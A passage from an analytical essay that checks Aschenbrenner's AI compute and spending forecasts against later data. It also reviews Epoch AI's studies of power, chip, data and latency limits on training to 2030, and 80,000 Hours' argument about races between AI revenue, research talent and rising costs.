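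Aschenbrenner thinks a cluster of about $100 billion, or less, will pretty likely be enough for AGI. He thinks the trillion-dollar cluster, the largest in the table, would be used for superintelligence, or for AGI "if AGI is harder than expected". He therefore puts more probability on the early part of the range than the worked example, which spreads it evenly. The table's 2028 row also matters more to his forecast than its final row.

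### The forecasts after one year

In mid-2025 a reader posted a detailed comparison of the essay's numbers with public data. Investment, chip production and electricity use were all growing about as fast as Aschenbrenner had forecast. Training compute was growing roughly on trend, but unevenly. xAI's Grok 3 had used about twice as much compute as the trend implied, while recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic had used between a third and a half of what it implied. AI revenue was several months behind the forecast.

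The largest clusters also seemed to be behind the table, which implies about 300,000 H100-equivalents by June 2025. The reader found no single training job on more than about 150,000. Later data close part of the gap. Epoch AI now puts the New Carlisle data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic, at 300,000 H100-equivalents on 23 June 2025. But a data centre can run many jobs at once, so its total capacity is an upper limit on the size of a training run there.

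The check provides much weaker support for the half of the growth that comes from algorithms. The reader estimated 0.55 OOMs a year, close to Aschenbrenner's 0.5, but considered anything from 0.2 to 0.8 plausible, which gives a range of 1.2 to 4.8 OOMs over six years. The estimate also relied partly on published claims about new optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training, and a commenter warned that few of these prove useful in large training runs. For unhobbling, the reader estimated 0.56 OOMs a year, with a range of 0.2 to 0.9, and admitted that the conversion was not rigorous. The agreement with Aschenbrenner's figures is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, because a wide range of other figures would also fit the data.

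### The largest clusters in 2026

Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2026, 1 million H100-equivalents and 1 GW, has come out close to right. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that New Carlisle was the largest AI data centre in November, with 1,037 MW available for its computing hardware, followed by xAI's Colossus 2 with 946 MW. These estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Epoch AI also recorded 760,000 H100-equivalents at Meta's Prometheus site in May and expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million in July.

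The cost fits too, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the price of such sites in the tens of billions of dollars. Tech Jack Solutions, a vendor's website, quotes an Epoch AI estimate of $35 billion for New Carlisle in May 2026. Epoch AI's latest estimate (2026) is that training compute has grown 5x a year since 2020, or 0.7 OOMs a year, slightly faster than Aschenbrenner assumed.

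Plans for 2028 fall short of the table. The largest site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028, less than a quarter of the 10 GW in the forecast. The shortfall in computing power is smaller. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, compared with 10 million in the table. The record for computing power at a single site would then grow about 2.2x a year from Colossus 2 in July 2026 to Hyperion, instead of the 3.2x that Aschenbrenner's trend requires. Epoch AI counts only projects that have started construction, so companies may still announce larger sites, but they have little time to build one for 2028.

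Power is also a poor guide to compute, because chips have become more efficient. Hyperion's planned 1,632 MW is about 0.44 kW for each H100-equivalent, less than half of what Aschenbrenner assumed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that performance per watt in AI supercomputers has improved by a factor of 1.34 a year. If that continued from 2024 to 2030, a cluster with the 100 million H100-equivalents he forecast for 2030 could run on less than 20 GW, without using a fifth of America's electricity.

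### A year's spending in 2026

In another table, Aschenbrenner forecast that worldwide AI investment would double each year. This annual total differs from the cost of one cluster because it covers many data centres, most of which don't train the largest models. The closest published figures are the total capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which include spending unrelated to AI and leave out every other company.

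| Year | Aschenbrenner's forecast of AI investment worldwide | Capital spending of the four companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $150 billion | $224 billion |
| 2025 | No figure | $413 billion |
| 2026 | About $500 billion | $720 billion to $740 billion (expected) |
| 2028 | About $2 trillion | Not yet known |
| 2030 | About $8 trillion | Not yet known |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Quartz (2026). The range for 2026 comes from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which adds up the companies' guidance at the end of October. Other reports give a higher number for 2026, including *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which counts as much as $828 billion for five companies. The fifth appears to be SpaceX, which now owns xAI and plans to spend $88.1 billion this year.

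Spending by the four companies grew by 84% in 2025 and will grow by about 77% in 2026, a little slower than doubling each year. At such rates, their spending alone would come close to $8 trillion in 2030. That is about a quarter of US GDP by Aschenbrenner's conversion, in which $1 trillion is about 3%. Spending therefore can't keep growing this fast much beyond the end of the decade unless AI greatly enlarges the economy, as Aschenbrenner predicts in his argument about spending.

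Signs of financial strain have already appeared. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting, gives the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Google and Meta, which is the cash left from their operations after capital spending. It fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to negative $45.2 billion a year later. Microsoft still had cash left over, and it lowered its 2026 guidance by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity, as Fitzgerald reports. The boom could continue despite one bad quarter, and both Google and Meta plan to raise more money from investors. But the companies can no longer pay for all of this growth out of current earnings, so its pace depends increasingly on how much investors will lend them.

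A single trillion-dollar cluster would cost more than the four companies together will spend in 2026. Amazon, the largest spender, would have to spend its entire 2026 budget of $220 billion every year for four and a half years to pay for one. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects a much smaller machine for June 2030, with $200 billion of hardware and a power demand of 9 GW. Epoch AI's work on lead times puts a trillion-dollar cluster nearer 2035.

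SpaceX may be an exception. According to Finance.ua, it plans to spend $278 billion in 2027 on its Colossus data centres in Tennessee, which would put one complex in the range that Aschenbrenner forecast for 2028. The figure is second-hand and hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's forecast that Colossus 2 will have 1,531 MW when construction ends in 2027. A site of that size would cost about $50 billion at New Carlisle's estimated cost per megawatt.

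If the trillion-dollar cluster arrives later than Aschenbrenner expected, the timing of his argument changes more than its logic. If the largest clusters grow more slowly than he expected but keep growing until 2035, the scale-up lasts longer and the drop at its end is smaller, so 2030 becomes somewhat less important. His guess that a $100 billion cluster will be enough for AGI can be tested sooner. On the cost trend in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the first $100 billion cluster would arrive around 2029, and New Carlisle's estimated cost is already ahead of that trend.

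## Epoch AI's studies of how far training can grow by 2030

Aschenbrenner expected training clusters to grow until nobody could pay for them. In August 2024, two months after his essay, Epoch AI published *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, in which Jaime Sevilla and colleagues mostly examined other limits. Training compute for the largest models was growing about 4x a year, faster than mobile phone use (2x) or solar power (1.5x) grew at their fastest. They estimated whether electricity, chips, data and the speed of communication between chips would allow that rate to continue until 2030.

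The largest training runs in 2024 took about 5e25 FLOP. If they kept growing fourfold a year, they would reach about 2e29 FLOP by 2030, the size Epoch AI found likely to be feasible by then. Such a run would be as large an increase in training compute over GPT-4 as GPT-4 was over GPT-2, a 2019 model that could write only rudimentary text.

### Four limits on a single training run

For power and chips, the researchers estimated how much will exist in 2030, what share one developer could devote to a single run, and how many FLOP that share would provide over two to nine months. For data, they estimated how much text, image and video a developer could train on. Latency, the time that chips spend waiting for one another, caps the size of a run no matter how many chips a developer owns.

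| Constraint | What one run could use in 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | No more than nine months of training | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Epoch AI gives each range an 80% chance of containing the true value. It expects power to run short first, and then chips.

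The target of 2e29 FLOP lies inside the ranges for power, chips and data, so a shortage of any of them could still prevent it. If power allowed only 2e28, the low end of the range for training spread across several sites, the fourfold annual growth would have to slow by about 2028. If power allowed 2e30, that growth could continue until at least 2031.

### Power

Epoch AI's estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips. An H100 needs 700 W by itself and about 1,700 W with its share of the servers, networking and cooling, so the whole cluster needed about 27 MW. A run of 2e29 FLOP is about 5,000 times larger, but it needs much less than 5,000 times the power, for three reasons:

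- Chips do about 1.28x more work per watt each year, or 4x more by 2030.
- Calculating with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones doubles the work per watt again.
- Training runs have been getting 20% longer each year, and a run that lasts 3x as long needs a third of the power at any moment.

Together these give a 24-fold saving. Dividing 5,000 by 24 gives a little over 200, and multiplying that by 27 MW gives roughly 6 GW. For comparison, the nearly 300 data centres of Northern Virginia, the largest hub in the United States, had connections for 5 GW in total.

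The estimate is sensitive to how long the run lasts. If runs lengthened by only 10% a year, the saving would be about 14-fold and the same run would need nearly 10 GW.

Epoch AI thought a single site could have 2 to 5 GW of power by 2030, so the largest runs would probably have to use several sites. Each site would process its own part of the data and exchange updates with the others after every batch. Signal travel would add only about 0.11 seconds to each exchange, even on an 11,000 km loop of fibre connecting the main American hubs. Google had already trained its Gemini Ultra model across more than one data centre.

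To estimate how much power several sites could supply, Epoch AI started with 40 GW of US data centre capacity in 2024 and assumed growth of 15% a year, which gives about 90 GW in 2030. Ordinary computing would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The largest company might hold a third of that and use 80% of its share for one run. That would provide about 8 GW, more than the 6 GW the run needs.

The 30 GW left for AI is the difference between two much larger numbers, so small changes in the growth rate affect it greatly. With total growth of 10% a year instead of 15%, only about 11 GW would remain for AI and 3 GW for the largest training run. But cloud companies could give AI some of the capacity they now plan for other uses.

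Later figures suggest that Epoch AI's 2024 estimate was too cautious about power supply. It put the largest company's capacity at about 10 GW in 2030. Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, later put US capacity for AI at about 5 GW and considered more than 50 GW plausible by 2030. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 and expected a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. The 2027 figure is an internal forecast, though, and OpenAI still has to build or rent most of that capacity.

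In its paper with EPRI, Epoch AI also revised its estimate of power demand. It expected the largest run in 2030 to need 4 to 16 GW, because the power needed for such runs would grow by 2.2x to 2.9x a year. The calculation is similar to the one for Llama. If each year compute grows 4.5x, chips do 1.4x as much work per watt and runs get 15% longer, power has to grow by 4.5 / (1.4 × 1.15), or about 2.8x. Epoch AI expected runs to lengthen by only 10% to 20% a year from then on, because a developer that spends a year on one run cannot use the better methods that appear in the meantime. If developers refuse longer runs, they may build larger clusters or accept slower growth in compute. The paper did not model whether suppliers could deliver that much power.

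More spending would also ease some of the shortage. In the 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that paying for all the power needed would add about 40% to the cost of the chips in 2030. Builders can finish gas and solar plants in under two years, and the United States added 250 GW of gas power between 2000 and 2010. But new transmission lines take about ten years, and new power plants had recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection. Allowing for such delays, Epoch AI thought a developer willing to pay for new power stations could get much more power by planning three to five years ahead. It left this extra power out of its estimates. A company that decided in 2027 to exceed the estimated 2030 limit could therefore do so between 2030 and 2032.

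### Chips

A run of 2e29 FLOP would take about 16 million H100s six months, assuming 8-bit numbers and 40% of the chips' top speed. Epoch AI later estimated that manufacturers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, so the run would need about four-fifths of that total.

In 2024, the shortage was mainly of high-bandwidth memory and of capacity to package it with processors. The processors themselves were not scarce, since two million H100s would use only about 5% of the yearly capacity of the TSMC production line that makes them. Epoch AI expected processor output to grow by 30% to 100% a year and each year's chips to be 44% faster than the previous year's. The total computing power of chips produced would then grow 1.9x to 2.9x a year.

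The actual rate has been in the upper part of that range. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. It had grown roughly 6x in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before the next generation of chips. Nvidia, the largest seller, recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July.

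That figure measures new chips, but developers can also use older ones. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the total stock of AI computing power had grown about 3.3x a year since 2022. The stock grew faster than recent sales because the period includes the surge of 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5x a year, the stock will eventually grow at about the same rate.

In the 2024 forecast's median case, one training run in 2030 could use 100 million H100-equivalents, or 26% of a world total of about 385 million. Even if the world total grew by 2.5x a year from 20 million at the end of 2025, it would reach 385 million in early 2029, which is soon enough for the forecast.

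### Data and latency

The data estimate uses the Chinchilla rule, named after a model from DeepMind. Under this rule, a developer gets the best result for a given amount of compute with about 20 tokens of training data for each of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Each token requires about 6 FLOP per parameter, so for *D* tokens the training compute *C* is

*C* = 6 × *D* × (*D* / 20) = 0.3*D*²

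The indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, which would support a training run of roughly 8e28 FLOP. Because compute grows with the square of the data, a run of 2e29 FLOP needs only about 800 trillion tokens. The web should grow by half by 2030, to about 750 trillion tokens, but developers discard much of it as low quality.

Epoch AI expected images and video to supply much of the rest. The internet has perhaps 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens for each image or second, these add about 400 trillion tokens. But the number of tokens per image or second could be anywhere from 2 to 290. Epoch AI called this an extremely rough guess, and the uncertainty helps explain why the range for data is the widest in the table. A model also might not learn to reason from video as well as it does from text.

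Developers can also use one model to generate synthetic training data for another, and keep only the answers that pass a check, such as a test for computer code. Epoch AI estimated that relying on synthetic data might double the compute a training run needs, and left such data out of its forecast because the evidence was mixed. In its 2025 report *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI was more confident that data would not run out by 2030, because models now generate much of their own training material as they practise reasoning on problems.

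Latency matters only for much larger runs. A model processes its training data in batches and has to finish each batch before starting the next, because each batch changes the model. Within a batch, the data passes through the layers in order, and chips exchange results at every layer, which causes delays that adding chips doesn't shorten.

A run of 6e31 FLOP under the Chinchilla rule would use 14 quadrillion tokens. With batches of 60 million tokens, the size people speculate OpenAI used for GPT-4, that is about 230 million batches. To finish in nine months, the run would have to process one every tenth of a second. Larger batches help only until the extra tokens add little to what the model learns from each batch. Even the low end of the latency range, 3e30 FLOP, is 15 times the 2030 target, so latency is not a reason to expect a slowdown around 2030.

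### From a time limit to a turning point

Epoch AI studied the period up to 2030. It did not predict that growth would stall then, and it gave no date for AGI. The cluster for a 2e29 FLOP training run would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The researchers thought such spending plausible, but whether companies would decide to pay for it was outside the scope of the study.

Other writers, including 80,000 Hours and Patel, also treat roughly 2030 as a turning point. Epoch's finding that growth can continue until 2030 is easily misread as a claim that growth will end then, which would need separate evidence. But proponents don't depend on that misreading, since Aschenbrenner had put the end of the scale-up around 2030 before the study came out, mainly because of cost.

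*AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, also stops at 2030 without predicting a break in the trend. Epoch AI extended current trends and checked whether anything would clearly stop them, instead of estimating each supply as in the 2024 study. It concluded that training compute would probably keep growing 4x to 5x a year, giving the largest models of 2030 about 1,000 times the compute of those in 2025. The hardware for training one would cost about $200 billion. The most credible reasons for a change in the trend were a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, shortages of chips or power, and AI that automates much of AI research, the last of which would speed progress up.

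*AI in 2030* explicitly rejects using these trends to date AGI. Epoch AI can extrapolate benchmark scores that are already rising, but not progress on abilities that no benchmark measures or that have not begun to improve. It also considers it unclear how much more compute AGI needs, whether new algorithms are needed too, and whether researchers would find them by 2030. People who make the 2030-or-later argument treat the unknown compute requirement as a reason to assign a high chance of AGI to the years of fast growth, while Epoch AI treats it as a reason not to forecast AGI from compute at all. Someone can hold both positions, but the 2030-or-later argument also needs an estimate of how likely various amounts of compute are to be enough, and neither the 2024 study nor *AI in 2030* gives one.

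### When one run needs too many of the world's chips

A footnote in *AI in 2030* gives a stronger reason to expect a turning point. Epoch AI expected the world's stock of AI computing power to grow 2.3x a year, about half as fast as the training compute of the largest models. It saw no conflict yet, because the largest training run used only about 2.5% of the stock while it was in progress. But the largest run's share has to rise every year that training compute grows faster than the stock.

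If training compute grows 4x a year, one training run would need about 40% of the world's AI chips by 2030. At 5x a year, it would need more than all of them. If runs also lengthened by 15% a year, these shares would fall by about half, to 20% and 60%, because each chip would be used for more time. In the 2024 study, Epoch AI considered 16% to 40% of the world's stock the most that a single run could use. By these figures, fourfold growth could continue until 2030 or a little later, but fivefold growth would have to slow before 2030.

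In May 2026, Epoch AI applied similar reasoning to companies. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had grown about 4x a year, while the world's stock had tripled in 2025. In an illustrative calculation, two companies start with a fifth of the world's compute and increase theirs a third faster than the world total grows. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Once their share can't rise further, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total.

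To keep total compute growing 4x a year, the industry would have to more than double its spending annually. Spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year, about 3% of US GDP. Epoch AI thought compute could not keep growing at this rate unless AI begins to transform the economy. But it saw no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029, since companies would still have their existing chips and buy better ones each year.

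On this account, growth slows in two stages. First, the largest developers can no longer increase their share of all chips, so the growth of their computing power falls from 4x or 5x a year to about 2.5x, the rate at which the total stock grows. Growth falls further when the industry stops increasing its spending. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys about 30% more computing power each year, so with flat budgets growth would eventually fall to 1.3x a year. The fall would be gradual, because even a constant budget would add many chips relative to the existing stock. Starting from growth of 2.5x a year, the stock would still grow by about 1.8x in the first year of flat spending, 1.6x in the second and 1.5x in the third, if nobody retired old chips.

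The first stage would lower the yearly chance of AGI only modestly. If better algorithms keep adding half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year to effective compute, a fall in compute growth from 4.5x to 2.5x a year lowers growth in effective compute from 1.15 to 0.90 OOMs a year, and the yearly chance of AGI falls by about a fifth. If compute grows by 1.3x a year, effective compute grows by 0.61 OOMs a year, and the yearly chance is a little more than half of what it was. As in Aschenbrenner's case, a larger drop requires slower algorithmic progress, and Epoch AI's figures for chips and power are not enough to determine how much slower it would be.

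### Longer waits for larger projects

In a 2025 post on lead times, the time between planning a project and using the result, Epoch AI predicts that growth in training compute will slow even if the chips and money are available. Investors don't know what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so Epoch AI expects them to pay for a tenfold increase, look at the returns, and decide about the next one. Each increase takes longer than the last because it requires a larger kind of construction project.

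| A lab's investment in compute | What the project requires | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| About $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| About $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | About 2 years |
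| About $300 billion | Building an advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and the amount was growing 2.2x a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, or around 2035 with the extra year that Epoch AI adds for each tenfold increase.

Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold increases, so the lead time for any one project grows by less than two years. The total delay reaches five years only because Epoch AI assumes that the delays accumulate from step to step. Epoch AI was also confident only that lead times would grow, not about how much. Near the end of the post, it compares a standard estimate of eight months for each tenfold increase, instead of a year, with a lower estimate of four months.

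The forecast covers all the compute a lab owns or rents. Epoch AI expected the largest training runs to keep growing 5x a year for another year or two, as labs devoted more of their chips to training. If so, a slowdown in construction would affect experiments and the number of users a lab can serve before it affected the largest runs.

Developments since then have gone against the forecast. The post cited Meta's Hyperion data centre as an example of a long lead time, with capacity forecast to exceed 1.5 GW in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now expects Hyperion to reach about that size in January 2028. Spending has also accelerated. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the amount in 2025. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's compute spending was growing 4x a year and had reached nearly $10 billion in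 the third quarter. The slowdown has not yet appeared at spending of tens of billions of dollars, but it may still come, because the longest lead times in the table apply to projects several times larger.

### How far along the path developers are

All these projections start from the growth rate of training compute, which Epoch AI has measured in several ways. In 2024, Epoch AI concluded that training compute was growing 4x to 5x a year, and that about 4x better described the largest models since 2018. For leading language models since 2020, Epoch AI now gives 5x, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Starting from 5e25 FLOP, six years of growth leads to 2e29 FLOP at 4x a year and nearly 8e29 FLOP at 5x. The higher figure is close to the median limit that Epoch AI calculated for chips.

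The largest training run with a published estimate is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used about 5e26 FLOP. That was more than twice what the trend of fourfold annual growth implied for 2025. A run of 2e29 FLOP would be 400 times larger. To reach it by the end of 2030, training compute would have to grow about 3x a year from Grok 4's release, which is slower than the historical rate. If nobody has completed a larger run than Grok 4's by the end of 2026, it would have to grow about 4.5x a year over the remaining four years.

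Outsiders can't tell which of those rates applies. Epoch AI has limited data on the training compute of closed models after early 2025, and there are no published estimates for the leading closed models of 2026. Companies with far more chips than xAI had in 2025 may have trained a model with more compute than Grok 4 without saying so. Or they may have used the chips for experiments, serving customers or many smaller training runs.

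Some indirect evidence points to smaller runs. In December 2026, backslashN, a user of the forum LessWrong, reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that Anthropic had said its frontier models mostly used no more than 1e26 FLOP, and often considerably less, including training after the initial stage. The 1e26 figure is about five times GPT-4's compute and a fifth of Grok 4's. Nesov replied that Anthropic's claim covers most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, but that the largest ones may have used more.

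If the report is accurate, some of the best models of 2026 used about an eighth of the compute that the fourfold trend implies for the largest run of that year. Capabilities have kept improving anyway. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Fable may be one of the larger models, so the record doesn't show that training compute has stopped mattering. But if better methods produced much of the year's progress, developers are still far from the physical limits on training runs, and slower growth in the size of those runs would reduce progress by less than the 2030-or-later argument assumes.

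## 80,000 Hours on the race between AI's returns and its rising costs

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, based his version of the argument on two ways AI might lift the limits on its own growth: earning money and doing research. He published it in March 2025 as *The case for AGI by 2030*, and 80,000 Hours released a heavily revised version in October 2026.

The charity advises people on choosing careers that do a lot of good, and it wants more of them to work on reducing the risks of AI. Todd ends the article by asking readers to study a guide to such careers, join a newsletter and apply for one-to-one advice. In 2025 he told a reader that, in his experience, nothing makes people take AI risk more seriously than believing powerful AI might come soon. The charity therefore has a reason to stress early dates, just as Aschenbrenner's investment firm gave him one. But its advice depends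 only on there being a substantial chance of AGI by 2030. Todd thinks it is overconfident to put that chance below 10%, and his own estimate is much higher.

### The supply of researchers

Aschenbrenner mentioned that AI companies would eventually run short of talented people to hire. Todd gives this limit as much weight as the limit on compute. He argues that steady algorithmic progress requires a workforce that keeps doubling, because discoveries get harder.

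80,000 Hours suggests that the AI research workforce may need to double every one to three years, and so far it has. OpenAI's staff grew tenfold, while Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's more than tripled over the same years. The number of machine learning papers doubles about every two years.

That range is too wide to confirm the slowdown that Todd expects in the early 2030s. Suppose 10,000 people now do the research that matters. If their number has to double every year, the field will need about 10 million people in ten years, which is hard to imagine. Doubling every three years would require about 100,000, the size of a medium-sized profession. Todd also admits that it's hard to decide whom to count, since AI companies employ many people who sell products or do unrelated research.

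The number of papers has grown about 1.4x a year, while algorithms have become 3x more efficient each year. A rough calculation assumes that algorithmic progress, measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs), is proportional to workforce growth. On that assumption, a shortage that cut workforce growth to 10% a year would eventually reduce the gain from algorithms to about 1.35x a year. Slower compute growth would reduce it further by limiting experiments.

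Todd's premise also helps with a weakness in Aschenbrenner's version, which measures the distance to AGI in OOMs even though AGI may need techniques nobody has found. Todd attributes recent progress to four "drivers": larger initial training runs, reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason, longer thinking time, and software that gives models tools and memory so they can act as agents. A new driver has appeared every year or two, and he thinks this will continue as long as compute and research talent keep growing. When that growth slows, new techniques should arrive less often, so the yearly chance of AGI would fall even if a missing technique is the main obstacle. A handful of drivers in a few years is too little evidence to estimate how much it would fall.

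In 2024 reinforcement learning, one of the four, used a tiny fraction of training compute, so companies could expand it much faster than their total compute. By October 2026 it used more than half, and from then on it could grow only about as fast as the total.

### Two races

Todd describes two races around 2030. In the revenue race, AI has to earn enough to pay for its next round of training before that round becomes unaffordable. In the research race, AI has to start contributing to algorithmic research before companies run out of human researchers to add. He expects the outcome of both to be clear by some point between 2028 and 2032. Either progress slows, or AI overcomes the limits and progress continues or speeds up.

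AI could win the research race without doing well in the wider economy. AI research happens on computers, AI developers understand it better than any other field, and nothing stops a company from using its own models. In 2025 Todd described how a company might devote most of its computing power to research for a while, make major progress or perhaps even reach AGI, and only then make money from it. Slow adoption by other businesses would therefore be weak evidence that AGI is far off.

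### From money to chip-making machines

In 2025 Todd listed money as the first limit. Companies such as Google and Microsoft could afford a training run costing about $10 billion in 2028. A run ten times larger would require hundreds of billions of dollars, more than those companies earned in a year. Another tenfold increase would require trillions. At that point, Todd wrote, AI would have to be a top military priority or already be earning trillions, in which case it would probably be AGI.

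By October 2026 Todd thought the trillions might be available, because on current trends AI revenue could reach that level in one to three years. 80,000 Hours now treats the supply of chips as the bigger problem. TSMC, which makes the leading AI chips, used to devote most of its advanced capacity to mobile phones. AI chip production could grow much faster than total chip production by taking over that capacity. In 2025 Todd thought TSMC could comfortably make five times as many AI chips. They now take up about half of its most advanced capacity, so their share can double only once more.

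According to Epoch AI, the computing power of newly sold AI chips grows about 2.5x a year. If each chip improves by 1.3x a year, as Todd assumes, then AI's use of factory capacity must grow about 1.9x a year. Even if TSMC expanded that capacity by 40% a year, AI's share of it would double to 100% in a little over two years, around the end of 2028.

After that, production of AI chips can grow only as fast as chipmakers build new factories, and those factories need lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the most advanced ones. Todd writes that even at maximum output, ASML may only be able to supply enough machines for world chip production to grow 20% a year from 2029. If chips also become 30% more efficient each year, computing power would grow by a factor of 1.2 × 1.3, or about 1.56, each year, which Todd rounds to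 50% growth.

The 20% figure is the least secure part of the calculation. Todd takes it from an interview with Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, and finds it consistent with a forecast by the AI Futures Project. In 2024 Epoch AI expected output of AI processors to grow by 30% to 100% a year until 2030, although some of that growth would come from capacity taken from phones.

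Older chips would soften this limit, as they would a freeze in spending. If growth in production suddenly dropped from 2.5x to 1.56x a year, total computing power would still grow about 1.9x in the first year and 1.7x in the third.

This change of limits makes the revenue race harder to win. If chip-making machines are the main limit, rather than money, revenue has to pay for a larger chip industry before it can pay for the next training run. Todd thinks it could. TSMC has invested only about $150 billion in the past five years, which is small compared with trillions in AI revenue. Electricity makes up little of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times as much for it. But Epoch AI puts the lead time for an advanced chip factory at four to five years, so money that arrives in 2029 would add few chips before 2033. To prevent a slow period, the revenue has to come well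 before the shortage.

### How slow the slow period would be

Todd's estimate of the slowdown also became milder. In 2025 he wrote that if compute and algorithmic efficiency grew 50% a year instead of tripling, a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take over 14 years instead of 2.5. This treats 1.5x as the combined yearly growth of compute and algorithms, which would multiply effective compute by about 290 in 14 years, a reasonable size for that leap. If each grows 1.5x, effective compute grows 2.25x a year, and the leap takes about 7 years.

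The revised article doesn't repeat the 14-year claim. 80,000 Hours now estimates that progress which used to take two years would take three to five if only compute slowed, and five to seven if growth in the workforce also slowed dramatically. The next table checks these figures, starting from the article's scale-up rates. The last column assumes that the chance of AGI falls in proportion to growth measured in orders of magnitude, as it would at the moment growth slows.

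| Case | Compute, per year | Algorithms, per year | Effective compute, per year | Time for two years' progress | Yearly chance of AGI compared with the scale-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-up | 4x | 3x | 12x | 2 years | 100% |
| Only compute slows | 1.56x | 3x | 4.7x | 3.2 years | 62% |
| Both slow | 1.5x | 1.5x | 2.25x | 6.1 years | 33% |
| Combined rate in the 2025 claim | Not separate | Not separate | 1.5x | 12.3 years | 16% |

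The new estimates are sound, and they imply that progress in the slow period is about twice as fast as the old estimates did. The lithography limit alone would cut the yearly chance of AGI by about two-fifths, so, as before, a larger drop depends on slower algorithmic progress.

### Two futures become three

In 2025 Todd suggested planning for two futures. Either AI would have transformative effects by about 2030, or progress would slow and the world would look more "normal". He gave them roughly equal odds, though his figure could vary between 30% and 80% depending on the day. He said a gradual slowdown or a conflict over Taiwan could push AGI into the early 2030s, but gave no probability for this.

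The revised article has three futures:

- **Fast, 40%:** AI has transformative effects within the next few years.
- **Medium, 30%:** AI falls short by 2029 and progress starts to slow, but the breakthrough still comes before 2036.
- **Other, 30%:** This includes a long future, in which AI masters well-defined tasks but the economy can't soon supply the computing power needed for the rest.

Todd assumes no major pause in AI development, and says that each figure could easily move by 25 percentage points.

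He still writes in his summary that we will likely "either reach AGI by around 2030 or see progress slow significantly". The medium future is consistent with this, because progress could slow and still lead to AGI in 2033. But it contradicts the stronger claim that AGI will probably come much later if it misses 2030, because the medium future accounts for half of the 60% probability left if the fast future fails. On these odds, if AGI hasn't arrived by 2030, it is as likely as not to arrive in the next six years.

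Todd also writes that the yearly chance of developing AI that can contribute to AI research "decreases substantially" if nobody has built it by 2028 to 2032. His three probabilities are about a broader breakthrough, but they give a rough estimate of how large a drop he has in mind. That estimate depends on when the fast future ends.

| Fast future ends | Average yearly chance before | Average yearly chance from then to the end of 2035 |
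|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | 20% | 9% |
| End of 2029 | 15% | 11% |
| End of 2030 | 11% | 13% |

The middle row fits his wording best, and in that row the chance falls by only a quarter. If the fast future lasts a year longer, the chance rises. These numbers are too rough to be precise, but they show a gentle decline in the early 2030s rather than a collapse.

Todd's growth rates also imply a gentle decline. From October 2026 to the end of 2029, effective compute would grow 12x a year, or 3.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) in total. Over the following six years it would grow by 2.1 OOMs if compute and algorithmic progress each slowed to 1.5x a year, or by 4.0 if only compute slowed. If each OOM is equally likely to bring AGI, and the first 3.5 have a 40% chance, then the six slower years still have a total chance of between 24% and 46%, because that period is longer. Todd's 30% is near the bottom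 of that range.

On Todd's odds, the yearly chance of AGI may drop most after 2035. If AGI had an even chance of arriving over the next 20 years, its yearly chance would average 3.4%. Much of the drop would come from what people had learned from the failures about how hard AGI is, and less from slower growth.

### The revenue race in 2026

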